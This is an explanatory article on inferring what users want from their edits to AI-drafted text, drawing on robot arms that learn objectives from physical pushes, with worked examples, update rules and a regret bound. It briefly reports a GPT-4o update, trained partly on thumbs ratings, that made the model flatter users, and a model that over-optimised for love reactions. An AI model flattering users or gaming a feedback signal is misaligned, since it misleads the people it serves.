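# Learning what users want from their edits to AI-written text, and what robots that learn from physical corrections can teach

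## Why would an edit say anything about what the user wants?

Many people now write with the help of a language model, a program that produces text in reply to a request. The model writes a draft, and the person changes it before using it. Each change, or *edit*, leaves a record of two texts, the one the model proposed and the one the person used. Researchers try to work out what the person wanted from these records, so that later drafts need less editing. Some years earlier, roboticists took up the similar problem of whether a robot can learn anything about how to do its job when a person pushes its arm off its path. They call the push a *correction*.

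### An email and a coffee mug

Suppose a user asks for an email to arrange a meeting, and the model drafts:

> Dear Dr Lee, I hope this finds you well. I would be delighted to meet on Tuesday at 3 pm to discuss the budget.

The user sends this instead:

> Hi Ana, can we meet Thursday at 3 about the budget?

Something about the draft did not suit the user. At least four explanations fit, and each makes a different prediction about the next email:

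- The user likes shorter emails. Later drafts should be short, whoever receives them.
- The user likes a less formal tone. "Dear Dr" should go, but a long and chatty email would be fine.
- The user is informal with Ana only, and would still write "Dear Dr" to a stranger.
- The user has no free time on Tuesday. Next week Tuesday may suit perfectly well, and the change of day holds no lesson about style.

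All four can be true at once. The user may also have meant only to change the day, and tidied up the rest while editing. Tone often depends on the recipient. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who writes informally to family and formally to colleagues. They add that a preference can drift over time, or depend on information the model never had. The user's calendar is an example of such information, unless the writing assistant can read it.

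In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017), a robot arm carries a person's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table, so high that the mug would break if it slipped. The person presses the arm down. Conventional controllers give way to the push but return to the planned path as soon as the person lets go, so the person has to keep pressing until the mug reaches the table. Bajcsy and colleagues argued that this wastes evidence. The robot had planned the best path by its own standard and the person still intervened, so the standard was probably wrong. A robot that draws this conclusion keeps the mug low for the rest of the trip. It may also do better elsewhere. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) points out that a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will also stay close to a second.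 A writing assistant that merely stores the message to Ana lacks this advantage, because that email has already been sent.

Both inferences assume that people intervene to make things better by their own standards. This is plausible because they could always have left things alone, with less effort. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats any such behaviour as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody lists the options. A person who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so switching it off is evidence that doing nothing looked worse to them. Similarly, the email user could have sent the draft unchanged.

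The assumption only has to hold on average. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which studies follow-up messages to a model rather than edits, states it as an inequality in which the user's expected satisfaction is higher with the response after the intervention than with the one before. The assumption can fail in a single conversation because the model misunderstands the message, the user moves on to the next step of the task, or the user's goals change. Misunderstanding is less of a worry with an edit, since the user writes the new version themselves.

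### Turning an edit into something a model can learn from

An *objective*, or reward function, is a rule that scores behaviours by how well they match what a person wants. In the robotics work, the score is the sum of the behaviour's *features*, each multiplied by a *weight*. Features are measurable properties, such as the height of the mug above the table or the number of words in an email. A weight sets how much a feature counts and in which direction, so someone who wants the mug low has a negative weight on height. The learner can measure the features but cannot see the weights, and often the person could not state them either.

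The draft to Dr Lee has 24 words and the edited version has 11. Suppose the user cares only about length, with a weight of −0.1 per word. The draft then scores −2.4 and the edited version −1.1.

Put the two texts together with a note of which one is better, and the result is a *preference pair*. To connect pairs with scores, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r for the score that the objective gives to a text. The probability that the person prefers the edited version is then

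P(edited preferred to draft) = exp(r(edited)) / [exp(r(edited)) + exp(r(draft))]

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Here the gap is 1.3, so the probability that a user with this objective prefers the shorter text is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.3)), or about 0.79. The remaining 0.21 allows for haste and mistakes. With equal scores, the probability is one half. Given many pairs, the learner looks for the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable.

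Other methods train a language model on the texts themselves. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) adjusts the model so that, given the request, it becomes more likely to produce the edited email the user sent. SFT does not use the draft.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) learns from both the draft and the edited version. Before DPO, the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a separate reward model to preference pairs and then train the language model to score well on it without drifting far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The Bradley-Terry formula can instead use a score computed from the language model itself, which is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between a text's probability under the model in training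 and its probability under a frozen reference copy. Training then makes the edited version more likely relative to the draft, and the largest changes come from pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

The last term is *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Gao and colleagues count it in tokens, the word fragments that language models work with, and use it to measure the user's effort. Counted in whole words and ignoring punctuation, the distance from the draft to the email to Ana is 19, made up of 13 deletions and 6 substitutions. A larger distance doesn't necessarily mean a more important edit. Changing only the day would have given a distance of 1, and deleting only "I hope this finds you well" would have given 6, but the wrong day would have caused a missed meeting, while the stale pleasantry would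 at worst have been mildly boring.

### What edits offer that ratings and paid comparisons do not

Developers like edits because users make them in the course of ordinary use. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, stress that users edit because they need the result, so nobody has to pay them, and their stake in the outcome gives some assurance of quality. A single record can also be used in several ways. The edited text can go into SFT, the original and edited texts form a pair for DPO, and reinforcement learning can try to reduce the edit distance. Gao and colleagues add that most users are not skilled at instructing a model and may not know all their own preferences, but they can fix a sentence that looks wrong.

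An edit also shows what a better version looks like. In a typical paid comparison, the model writes both candidates and an annotator picks one. If the model never writes a one-line email that opens with "Hi Ana", no annotator can choose it, but a user who is editing can type it. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) regard this as a main advantage of edits, because the user steers the search towards good texts. Their approach, *coactive learning*, requires only that the edited text be better than the draft on average, even if it isn't ideal. This is a sensible standard for email, where people fix what bothers them and press send.

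Paid comparisons still let a developer choose the questions, put the same pair to several people and check the answers. But the work is expensive, especially when it needs experts. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) asked nurse practitioners to check 25 simulated edits to hospital summaries. The 75 judgments took 22.5 hours, or 18 minutes each. The task was to check edits, not to choose between two texts, but it gives an idea of how long careful reading takes in a specialised field.

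It is also unclear whose preferences the annotators express. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, object that annotators follow the developer's guidelines and may not share the priorities of everyday users. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that annotators always have a preference to report. People asked for an opinion tend to give one, and may form it on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In an analysis of two datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer are mostly sound, so this figure is not a general error rate for paid comparisons. A user editing an email may also form a view of the greeting only after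 seeing "Dear Dr Lee" on the screen.

Like edits, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from real users and need no annotators, but users rarely give them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google and found ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. They attribute this to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot received a "love" reaction, which users often gave as a warm way to end a conversation.

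The few ratings users give carry little detail. A thumbs-down on the draft to Dr Lee would not show whether the greeting or the day was wrong. A thumbs-up can mislead a learner. When Han and colleagues trained a model to earn more love reactions, it got up to 28% more of them in a live test, but pushing too hard for them produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added thumbs ratings to the training signal. The company believes this helped make the model flatter its users, and it withdrew the update within days. A user who dislikes a gushing sign-off can delete it, and the deletion shows exactly which words they didn't want.

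But more detail does not guarantee better training. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether a model gains more from the content of users' mid-chat complaints and requests than from knowing only whether the user was pleased. The content helped on a set of short questions but not on a set of longer, more complex ones. Edits are also available in fewer situations than chat feedback, because they exist only where the user keeps a text, such as an email, a clinical note or a piece of code. And an untouched draft has an edit distance of zero whether the user loved it or had no time to change it.

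### Noise, ambiguity and surface copying

A learner can still draw the wrong lesson from an edit. One cause is noise, meaning changes that do not reflect what the person wants. Losey and colleagues ran into this problem with robot arms. People who push an arm with many joints rarely change only what they intend to, so a robot that treats every part of the push as deliberate learns things nobody meant to teach. Likewise, the user who changed "at 3 pm" to "at 3" may have no preference about "pm".

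Even when every change is deliberate, the reason for an edit can be ambiguous. The earlier user had a weight of −0.1 per word. Another user might be indifferent to length but dislike formality, with a weight of −1.3 on a feature that is 1 for the draft and 0 for the edited version. The gap in scores is 1.3 and the probability is 0.79 for both users, so they cannot be told apart from this single pair, although they want quite different emails next time. The reason may also lie outside the text, as with the busy Tuesday, and this seems to be common. Jeong and colleagues examined AI-drafted notes from 30,000 patient encounters and estimate that in more than 45% of the notes, clinicians added or changed something the model's inputs could not support.

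In surface copying, the learner reproduces the visible changes but misses the objective behind them. After enough edits like the one to Ana, a model might open a letter of condolence with "Hi" or propose Thursdays without access to a calendar. Jeong and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained models on simulated clinician edits to hospital summaries. The new summaries became more like those clinicians had written, but they also contained more statements with no basis in the patient's records.

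## How does a robot infer an objective from a push?

### From disturbance to evidence

An arm that drifts back to its planned path after a push is doing what its designers intended. The most common way to control a robot that works near people is *impedance control*, which Hogan set out in *Impedance Control* in 1985. Hogan had in mind tasks such as drilling, grinding and using tools with an artificial limb, where controlling the arm's position is not enough because the arm and the object press on each other. Hogan proposed treating the surroundings as a source of "disturbances" and choosing how stiffly the arm should respond to them.

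In the simple version that Bajcsy and colleagues ran on their robot, the motor command is

u_r = K(q_r − q) + B(q̇_r − q̇)

q is the arm's position, q_r is the planned position for that moment, and q̇ and q̇_r are the corresponding velocities. The stiffness K makes the arm behave like a spring attached to the plan, and the damping B keeps the arm from bouncing. If the stiffness is 200 newtons per metre, holding the mug 10 cm below the planned path takes a steady 20 newtons, about the weight of two 1 kg bags of sugar.

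A person can therefore push the arm out of position without changing where it is heading, a limitation Losey and O'Malley (2017) complained about in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. In Hogan's design, a supervisory program plans the movement and sends commands to a lower-level controller. The program does not use sensor readings to revise those commands while the arm is moving. This is sensible for a drill, because a hard spot in a metal plate is no reason to put the hole somewhere else. But a push from a person may well be a reason to carry the mug differently.

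Bajcsy and colleagues kept impedance control, because it makes the arm safe to touch, and added a step in which each push changes the objective the robot plans with. Losey and colleagues point out that a robot that ignores pushes is in effect assuming that every push is equally likely, whatever the person wants, so it can't learn anything about the objective from a push. To learn from pushes, the robot needs a model of which pushes a person with a given objective would make.

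### The hidden weights

The reward at each moment has two parts:

r = θ·φ − λ‖u_h‖²

The vector φ lists the features, such as the mug's height and tilt, each scaled between 0 and 1. The vector θ lists their hidden weights, so θ·φ is the weighted sum. In the second part, u_h is the force the person applies and λ is a positive constant, so any push lowers the score. A robot that left all the work to the person would score badly, even if the mug followed a perfect path.

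A decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The hidden part here is θ, and the person's pushes are the observations. Linking the two takes an *observation model*, an assumption about how likely a person is to make each possible correction, given their objective. Bajcsy and colleagues chose

P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) ∝ exp(Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ))

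where x is the current state of the arm. Q is the total reward from this moment on if the push and the motor command act together now and the robot behaves ideally afterwards. Good pushes are exponentially more likely than bad ones, but bad ones still happen. Roboticists call such a person noisily rational. Jeon and colleagues offer a justification for the exponential form. If all one knows is that people's choices fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average, this is the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions. The larger the shortfall, the flatter the distribution.

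In principle, the robot can use Bayes' rule to infer θ. It starts with a belief about θ, and after each push it gives more credence to the weights that made the push likely. It also works out the best action under its current belief, including actions that are useful only for what they might reveal. In practice, nobody can compute this fast enough. Losey and colleagues note that the solvers of the day could not find an exact solution within a second even for a toy problem with a four-dimensional state. An arm with seven joints has fourteen dimensions of position and velocity, plus the weights, and it has to respond while the person's hand is still on it.

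### Three shortcuts

Bajcsy and colleagues first let the robot plan as if it were about to learn θ at the next moment. This separates planning from learning, but it also means the robot never acts to gain information. For example, it will not lower the mug a little to see whether the person relaxes, because it plans as if it will learn θ anyway.

They also replaced the full belief about θ with its single most probable value, written θ̂. The robot then keeps no record of how uncertain that estimate is, so it plans from θ̂ the same way after one ambiguous nudge as after ten consistent ones.

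The remaining shortcut is to plan one whole path rather than solve for what to do in every position the arm might reach. The robot computes the path from start to goal that scores highest under its current weights, then tracks it with impedance control. If ξ is a path and Φ(ξ) is the sum of its features along the way, the planned path ξ_r maximises θ̂·Φ(ξ). This is quick enough to repeat after every push, but both papers acknowledge that it doesn't suit preferences about timing, such as wanting the robot to slow down near a child.

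Working with paths also simplifies the observation model, since scoring a path is much easier than computing Q. But it creates a new difficulty, because the robot's sensors register a force at one moment, not a path.

### Guessing the path the person had in mind

The robot fills the gap by bending its own plan in the direction of the push:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U

The result, ξ_h, is the *intended trajectory*, the path the person would supposedly have preferred. U contains the person's force at the moment of contact and zeros everywhere else. The positive number μ sets how far a push of a given strength bends the path. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the push to neighbouring points, so the path bends smoothly.

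For example, suppose a path has seven evenly spaced points with both ends fixed, and A penalises differences between neighbours, as it does in Losey and colleagues' work. A push that lowers the middle point by 12 cm also lowers the points on either side by 8 cm and the next ones by 4 cm. Without the coupling between neighbours, only the middle point would move, leaving a spike in the path. Jeon and colleagues describe the same construction as finding the path closest to the original that passes through the corrected point and keeps the same endpoints.

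The idea came from Losey and O'Malley, whose robot took the bent path as its new plan without learning an objective. They looked for a bend that followed the person's force while keeping jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) low. People's reaching movements have low jerk, so such a bend should feel natural. They also had to predict the rest of the push, and assumed the person would keep pressing with the same force. Bajcsy and colleagues dropped that prediction and used the bent path as evidence of what the person wanted.

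The bent path is still a guess at what the person wants. A person who presses the mug down halfway across the room may want it low for the whole trip, or only while it passes under a lamp, and the formula produces the same bend for both. Because the endpoints are fixed, a person can't use a push to tell the robot to put the mug on the other table. The overall timing is fixed too. The shape of the bend depends on a matrix chosen by the designers, which was based on acceleration in the 2017 version and on velocity in the later one.

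With an intended path in hand, the observation model becomes

P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

People who push a robot tend to ask for a path that scores well by their own objective and stays close to the robot's current plan. Distance from the plan represents effort, because changing the path more takes a harder push.

### The update rule

The last formula gives only relative probabilities. To get actual ones, the robot must divide by the total over every path the person might have intended, and this total depends on θ. Bajcsy and colleagues estimated it with *Laplace's method*, which replaces the exponent with a quadratic curve around one point. The total then has a known formula. They expanded around the robot's own plan and obtained

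P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ≈ exp(θ·[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)] − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

The approximation uses the planned path in place of all the alternatives. It is most accurate for weights near the current estimate, because the planned path is the best one under those weights. Under very different weights, other paths are better, and the approximation leaves them out.

Two more ingredients complete the derivation. The robot starts from an initial guess θ̂⁰, with a bell-shaped prior around it whose width depends on a constant α. And it assumes that corrections are independent of one another once θ is fixed, so their log-probabilities simply add up. The best estimate is then the θ that maximises

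Σ θ·[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)] − ‖θ − θ̂⁰‖² / 2α

with the sum running over all corrections so far. The effort term has gone. It depends on how far the path moved but not on θ, so it takes the same amount off the score of every candidate and cannot affect which one wins.

λ drops out only because of the approximation. Take a single feature that changes in direct proportion to the displacement Δ of the path. If one computes the total exactly and ignores the prior, the most probable weight is 2λΔ. The same push then implies a stronger preference when pushing takes more effort, which makes sense because few people struggle against a stiff arm over something trivial. The approximate version, starting from a weight of zero, gives αΔ, so the designer's choice of α determines how strong a preference the person's effort implies.

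Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives the rule the robot runs:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + α[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]

The weight on a feature goes up if the intended path has more of that feature than the plan, and down if it has less. Losey and colleagues call this *all-at-once* learning, because one push can change every weight. The constant α, introduced as the width of the prior, acts as the learning rate.

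If a push moved only one point of the path, without spreading to its neighbours, the rule would be identical to a standard algorithm for coactive learning, which asks users only for an improvement on the system's proposal. Bajcsy and colleagues derived the rule differently, by starting with a model of a noisily rational person and simplifying it. The model assumes that the person picks a nearly ideal push from all possible pushes. The simplifications remove this demanding assumption, and the final rule depends only on a comparison between two paths.

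A Bradley-Terry learner changes its weights very little when it already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin. The all-at-once rule instead takes a full step after every push, however well the current weights explain it, so it keeps changing the weights until the person stops pushing.

### One update for a coffee cup

Suppose a robot learns weights for two features, the cup's average height above the table and its average tilt, both on a scale from 0 to 1. (A third feature, the length of the path, has a fixed weight, so we can ignore it here.) The robot starts with a weight of 0 on height and −0.5 on tilt, so its plan keeps the cup fairly level but high. The person presses the arm down, and the wrist turns slightly, tipping the cup. With α = 1, the update is as follows.

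| Feature | Planned path | Intended path | Difference | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Tilt | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

Under the old weights, the robot's plan scored −0.05 and the intended path −0.10, so the robot ranked its own plan higher. Under the new weights, they score −0.28 and −0.23, so the intended path ranks higher. The robot then computes the best path from start to goal under the new weights instead of adopting the bent path, so it may keep the cup low in places the push never reached.

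The person wanted the lower height. The change in the tilt weight is a mistake, because the robot now penalises spilling coffee less than before. The rule does not separate the intended change from the accidental one, so the same group later tested a version that updates only one feature at a time.

A real push also lasts longer than one step of the calculation, and the robot applies the rule at every step while contact continues. If the robot updates ten times a second, a two-second push produces twenty updates. A rate of α = 1 would move the weights far beyond sensible values, so designers have to tune α to how often the robot updates as well as to the strength of people's preferences.

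### Does it work with real people?

Losey and colleagues first tested in simulation how much the shortcuts hurt performance. A point moving in a plane carried a virtual cup, and a simulated person wanted the cup nearer the table. The comparison method kept a full belief about θ, which was feasible only because θ had two possible values. Regret measured how far the result fell short of the best possible one. When the simulated person behaved as the observation model predicts, normalised regret was 0.55 for the full belief and 0.62 for the fast rule. Both did far better than impedance control. But the comparison method also planned as if θ were about to become known, so the simulation could not show how much a robot loses by never probing for information.

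The first user study compared learning with impedance control on a JACO2, a commercial arm with seven joints. The ten participants came from the Berkeley campus and had technical backgrounds, but none had used this robot before. In each of three tasks, the arm carried a cup incorrectly by tilting it, holding it too high above the table, or passing it over a laptop. Every participant used both versions of the robot, in varying order, and tried each task twice per version after a practice task. Bajcsy and colleagues showed participants the path the robot would take and the path it should take, and asked them to correct it with as little intervention as possible.

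People used less force with the learning robot (F(1,116) = 86.29), spent less time in contact with it (F = 75.52), and ended up with paths closer to the target (F = 21.85). An F value compares the difference between the two robots with the remaining variation in the data, and a value near 1 would suggest no difference. All three results had p < 0.0001. Questionnaire answers, on a seven-point scale where higher is better, were more mixed.

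| What participants rated | Impedance | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what they wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| It needed little correcting | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| It worked with them | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| They could anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Its response did not surprise them | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The first three differences are large and statistically clear, but the two about predictability are not significant (p = 0.82 and 0.37). One participant said that after a hard enough push the robot would "seem to fall into another mode". The impedance robot acts like a spring, which is easy to understand after a few tries, and people did slightly better with it on their second attempt but not with the learning robot. When the learning robot changes its weights, it replans the whole path, and the person sees only the resulting motion. It keeps resisting gently in the direction of its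 current plan so that the person can feel whether it still needs correcting, but judging by the ratings, this was not enough to make it easier to predict.

The impedance robot had no way to improve during a task, so the result on force is less impressive than it looks. The stronger evidence is that a rule built on so many approximations worked with untrained people pushing a real arm. But the conditions were favourable. Each task had only one unknown weight, so the robot could misjudge how much the person cared about the cup's height, but could not mistake a concern about height for one about tilt. The researchers also supplied the objective, because they could not read participants' private preferences and score the robot against them. The study therefore tested whether people can convey a goal they have just been shown, not the harder question of whether pushes reveal the half-formed preferences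 people have in their own kitchens.

### What the method takes for granted

Bajcsy and colleagues gave the robot a list of features and had it learn only their weights, so it cannot learn a preference that depends on a feature missing from the list. Even with a complete list, the reason for a push can be ambiguous because one push can change several features. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. People also cannot express some wishes by moving the arm. For example, if a cup is too close to a laptop, moving the arm elsewhere does not change the distance between them.

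Ngui and colleagues tried keeping the robot's motion fixed and letting the person rearrange the scene. In one test, a cup stood beside a laptop that the robot was supposed to avoid. When trained on corrections to the arm, all four models learned to avoid the place where the laptop and cup had been, rather than the laptop itself. When the training data instead showed the laptop being moved away, one model roughly learned to avoid the laptop. The researchers produced these examples themselves, so the test shows what each kind of correction can convey, not which kind people would choose to give.

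The formula computes an intended path from any force, even an accidental bump. People also sometimes push a robot deliberately when it isn't failing. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes earlier work in which people stepped in sooner when a robot seemed more competent, and sometimes corrected it needlessly. Perhaps they could tell earlier where a competent robot was going and didn't wait to see whether it would get there.

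The timing of a correction is informative, but the all-at-once rule ignores it. Wang and colleagues found that including timing helped a robot infer the person's goal from the first movement of the arm, though it did little to identify the exact requirements of the task. With the all-at-once rule, the robot also learns nothing when the person doesn't push. Without any force, the intended path equals the plan, so the difference is zero and the weights don't change, whether the person is watching contentedly or has left the room.

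The intended path has to score higher than the planned one by the person's true objective, but it doesn't have to be the best path available. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) argue that a correction may be merely an acceptable way out of a bad situation. They used 876 corrections from 120 people to train models on pairs in which the corrected path counts only as better than the rest of the robot's plan. These pairs were particularly useful for inferring people's goals, which suggests that a robot can learn a good deal without treating corrections as ideal behaviour.

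This supports the all-at-once rule, which also compares a correction only with the plan. But the rule's updates depend on the size of the difference as well as its direction. Someone who shoves the cup almost down to the table to make a point will produce a bigger update than someone who guides it carefully to the height they want.

Adding up the log-probabilities treats every correction as independent evidence. But the twenty updates from a single two-second push aren't independent, because they all come from one decision. Some corrections also make sense only together. To steer a cup around a vase, a person might first pull the robot's arm towards themselves and then swing it sideways. Taken alone, the first pull suggests that they want hot coffee closer to their body, and the robot will have adjusted its weights accordingly before the second correction arrives. Losey and colleagues mention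 later work by Li and others that interprets such sequences as a whole.

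## Does the robot's inference apply to edited text?

The robot's update rule compares the features of two behaviours, which don't have to be paths. It applies equally to a draft and its edited version, as long as somebody can measure their features.

### The same rule for rankings, paths and texts

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) proposed the rule, called the *preference perceptron*, for search engines and film recommendations five years before Bajcsy and colleagues derived it for a robot arm that learns from pushes. If a user clicks the second and fourth search results, the system can infer that a ranking with those two on top would have been better than its own. The paper also mentions people who correct a machine translation of a wiki page, so edited text was among the intended uses from the start.

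In round t, the system receives a request x_t and returns the output y_t that scores highest under its current weights w_t. The person responds with an improved output ȳ_t, and the system computes

w_{t+1} = w_t + φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t)

where φ(x, y) lists the features of output y as a response to request x. This is the all-at-once rule with a learning rate of 1. A user who edits an email supplies ȳ_t directly, so the system doesn't have to guess it from a push.

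Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, applied the preference perceptron to robot arms that did household chores or moved groceries past a checkout. Users first watched the planned motion in a simulator. They could then pick a better one from a ranked list or move one point on the path, by hand on one robot and on a screen for the other. The robots learned between runs, so giving this feedback is closer to editing a draft than to pushing a moving arm. Five people trained the checkout robot on ten tasks. On average, each task took about three choices from the list, two hand corrections and five and a half minutes.

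### An edit as a choice between two texts

To treat feedback as a choice from a set of options C, Jeon and colleagues also need a *grounding function* ψ, which turns each option into a behaviour that the objective can score. The probability that the person chooses option c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and a larger β means a person who picks good options more reliably. For a push, the options are all the ways the person could have moved the arm at that moment, and the grounding function is the formula that bends the path. Jeon and colleagues list "improvement" as a separate kind of feedback. It has only two options, the robot's behaviour and the person's better version, and the grounding function leaves both as they are.

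An edit fits the second description. With C = {draft, edited version} and β = 1, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

Under this reading, the learner gets rather little information from an edit. From the email to Ana, it concludes that the user prefers 11 words to 24, but it can't tell whether 5 would have been better still. If C instead contained every email the user could have written, stopping at 11 words would be evidence against 5. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid in which a robot must reach a goal without dirtying a rug. Comparing two paths that both end at the goal gives no information about whether the goal matters, but a full demonstration does, because the person could have gone somewhere else. Likewise, both versions of the email ask for a meeting, so the pair alone contains no evidence that the user wanted one.

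The larger set of options is a guess, however. The user may never have thought of the five-word version, or may have decided that further cutting wasn't worth the trouble. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner that guesses the unseen options wrong can infer a worse reward. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) sorts such mistakes into classes, which differ in how they affect the inferred reward and the robot's performance. Some are harmless on average. With only two options, the learner has less to guess because both texts are recorded.

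Even so, the pair is an odd sort of comparison. An annotator's choice can go either way, but in the record of an edit the user's own text wins every time. Misra and colleagues worked out a condition under which the Bradley-Terry model still holds. Write q(y′ | x, y) for the probability that the user turns text y into y′, and π*(y | x) for the probability that an ideal assistant would write y. (Ideal here means that its texts need little editing, without straying too far from the original model.) The condition is

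q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

Under this condition, if the ideal assistant is n times as likely to write the better of two texts as the worse one, users turn the worse text into the better one n times as often as the reverse. This makes proofs easier but probably doesn't describe how people type. Deleting "I hope this finds you well" takes a moment, while adding it takes 26 keystrokes. If the email is equally good with and without the phrase, the condition requires both edits to be equally common. Real users would surely delete it more often, and the learner would then infer a preference for brevity that partly reflects a wish to do less work.

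### Updating the weights after one email

Suppose a writing assistant measures the length and formality of an email, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It starts with both weights at zero and uses a step size of 0.5. The edit to the email for Dr Lee then has this effect:

| Feature | Draft | Edited version | Difference | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
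| Formality | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.30 |

The draft now scores −0.47 and the edited version −0.165, so the assistant correctly ranks the edited version higher. Formality gets the larger weight only because it changed more on the scale the designers happened to choose. The change from Tuesday to Thursday has no effect because neither feature measures it.

Next, the user asks for an email to a stranger, Professor Okafor, requesting a copy of a paper. The assistant considers four candidates.

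| Candidate | Length | Formality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and formal | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.470 |
| Short and formal | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.315 |
| Long and chatty | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.235 |
| Short and chatty | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.135 |

It chooses the last and writes something like "Hi, can you send me your paper?" The user may dislike this, since they were informal only because Ana is a friend. The rule allows for such distinctions because φ depends on the request as well as the output. The designers could replace the formality feature with two, one for emails to friends and one for emails to strangers. Jain and colleagues did something similar with pairs of object properties, so that their robot could learn to keep liquids away from electronics without keeping them away from every object on the table.

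A worse problem is that the word "Paper?" would beat all four candidates. With a length of 0.05 and no formality, it scores −0.0125. When both weights are negative, shorter and less formal text always scores higher, even if the user's edit was moderate. A robot has the same kind of objective, but its arm must reach the goal and cannot pass through the table. An assistant needs some equivalent, such as a feature for whether the email does what the user asked, or a penalty for writing differently from the original model.

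### Why an improvement is enough

The email to Ana is probably not the best the user could have written, and the preference perceptron does not need it to be. Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that the user judges outputs by a hidden utility U(x, y) = w*·φ(x, y), where w* are the true weights. Let y*_t be the best possible output in round t. Feedback is *α-informative* if

U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t) ≥ α[U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t)] − ε_t

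The left side is the improvement from the user's edit, and the square brackets contain the largest improvement any edit could have made. α is the share of that largest improvement that the user achieves. It lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the robot's learning rate. The slack ε_t, which is never negative, makes up the difference when the user achieves less than this share.

Say the draft is worth 2 to the user and a perfect email would be worth 10. An edit that raises the value to 4 gains 2 out of a possible 8, so it meets the condition with α = 0.25 and no slack. With the same α, a careless edit that lowers the value to 1 loses 1 when the condition requires a gain of 2, so the slack ε_t is 3. The algorithm doesn't use α or the slack, which appear only in the analysis.

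The analysis concerns *regret*, the gap in utility between the best possible output and the one the system produced, averaged over all T rounds. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that

average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (1/αT) Σ ε_t

where R is the greatest length that a feature vector can have. The proof is short.

1. The weight vector grows slowly. Each update changes its squared length by 2w_t·[φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t)] plus the squared length of the difference in brackets. The first of these terms cannot be positive, because y_t had the highest score under w_t. The other is at most 4R². Starting from zero, the weight vector therefore has a length of at most 2R√T after T rounds.
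2. The product of w* with the final weights equals the total gain from all the edits, because each update adds w*·[φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t)], which is the utility gained in that round.
3. The product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths, so the total gain is at most 2R√T‖w*‖.
4. By the definition of α-informative feedback, the total gain is at least α times the total regret, minus the total slack. Combining this with step 3 and dividing by αT gives the bound.

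If the system kept producing poor drafts, users would keep making large improvements, and the total improvement would soon exceed the limit in step 3. No step of the argument depends on a perfect answer.

Suppose R and ‖w*‖ are both 1, so two outputs can differ in utility by at most 2. If users achieve half the possible improvement and there is no slack, average regret is at most 0.4 after 100 emails and 0.04 after 10,000. If they achieve only a tenth, the limit is 2 after 100 emails, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 2, and 0.2 after 10,000. Even with perfect answers (α = 1), regret would still shrink in proportion to 1/√T. Shivaswamy and Joachims show that no algorithm can do better in general, because each new request may depend on a feature that has not come up before.

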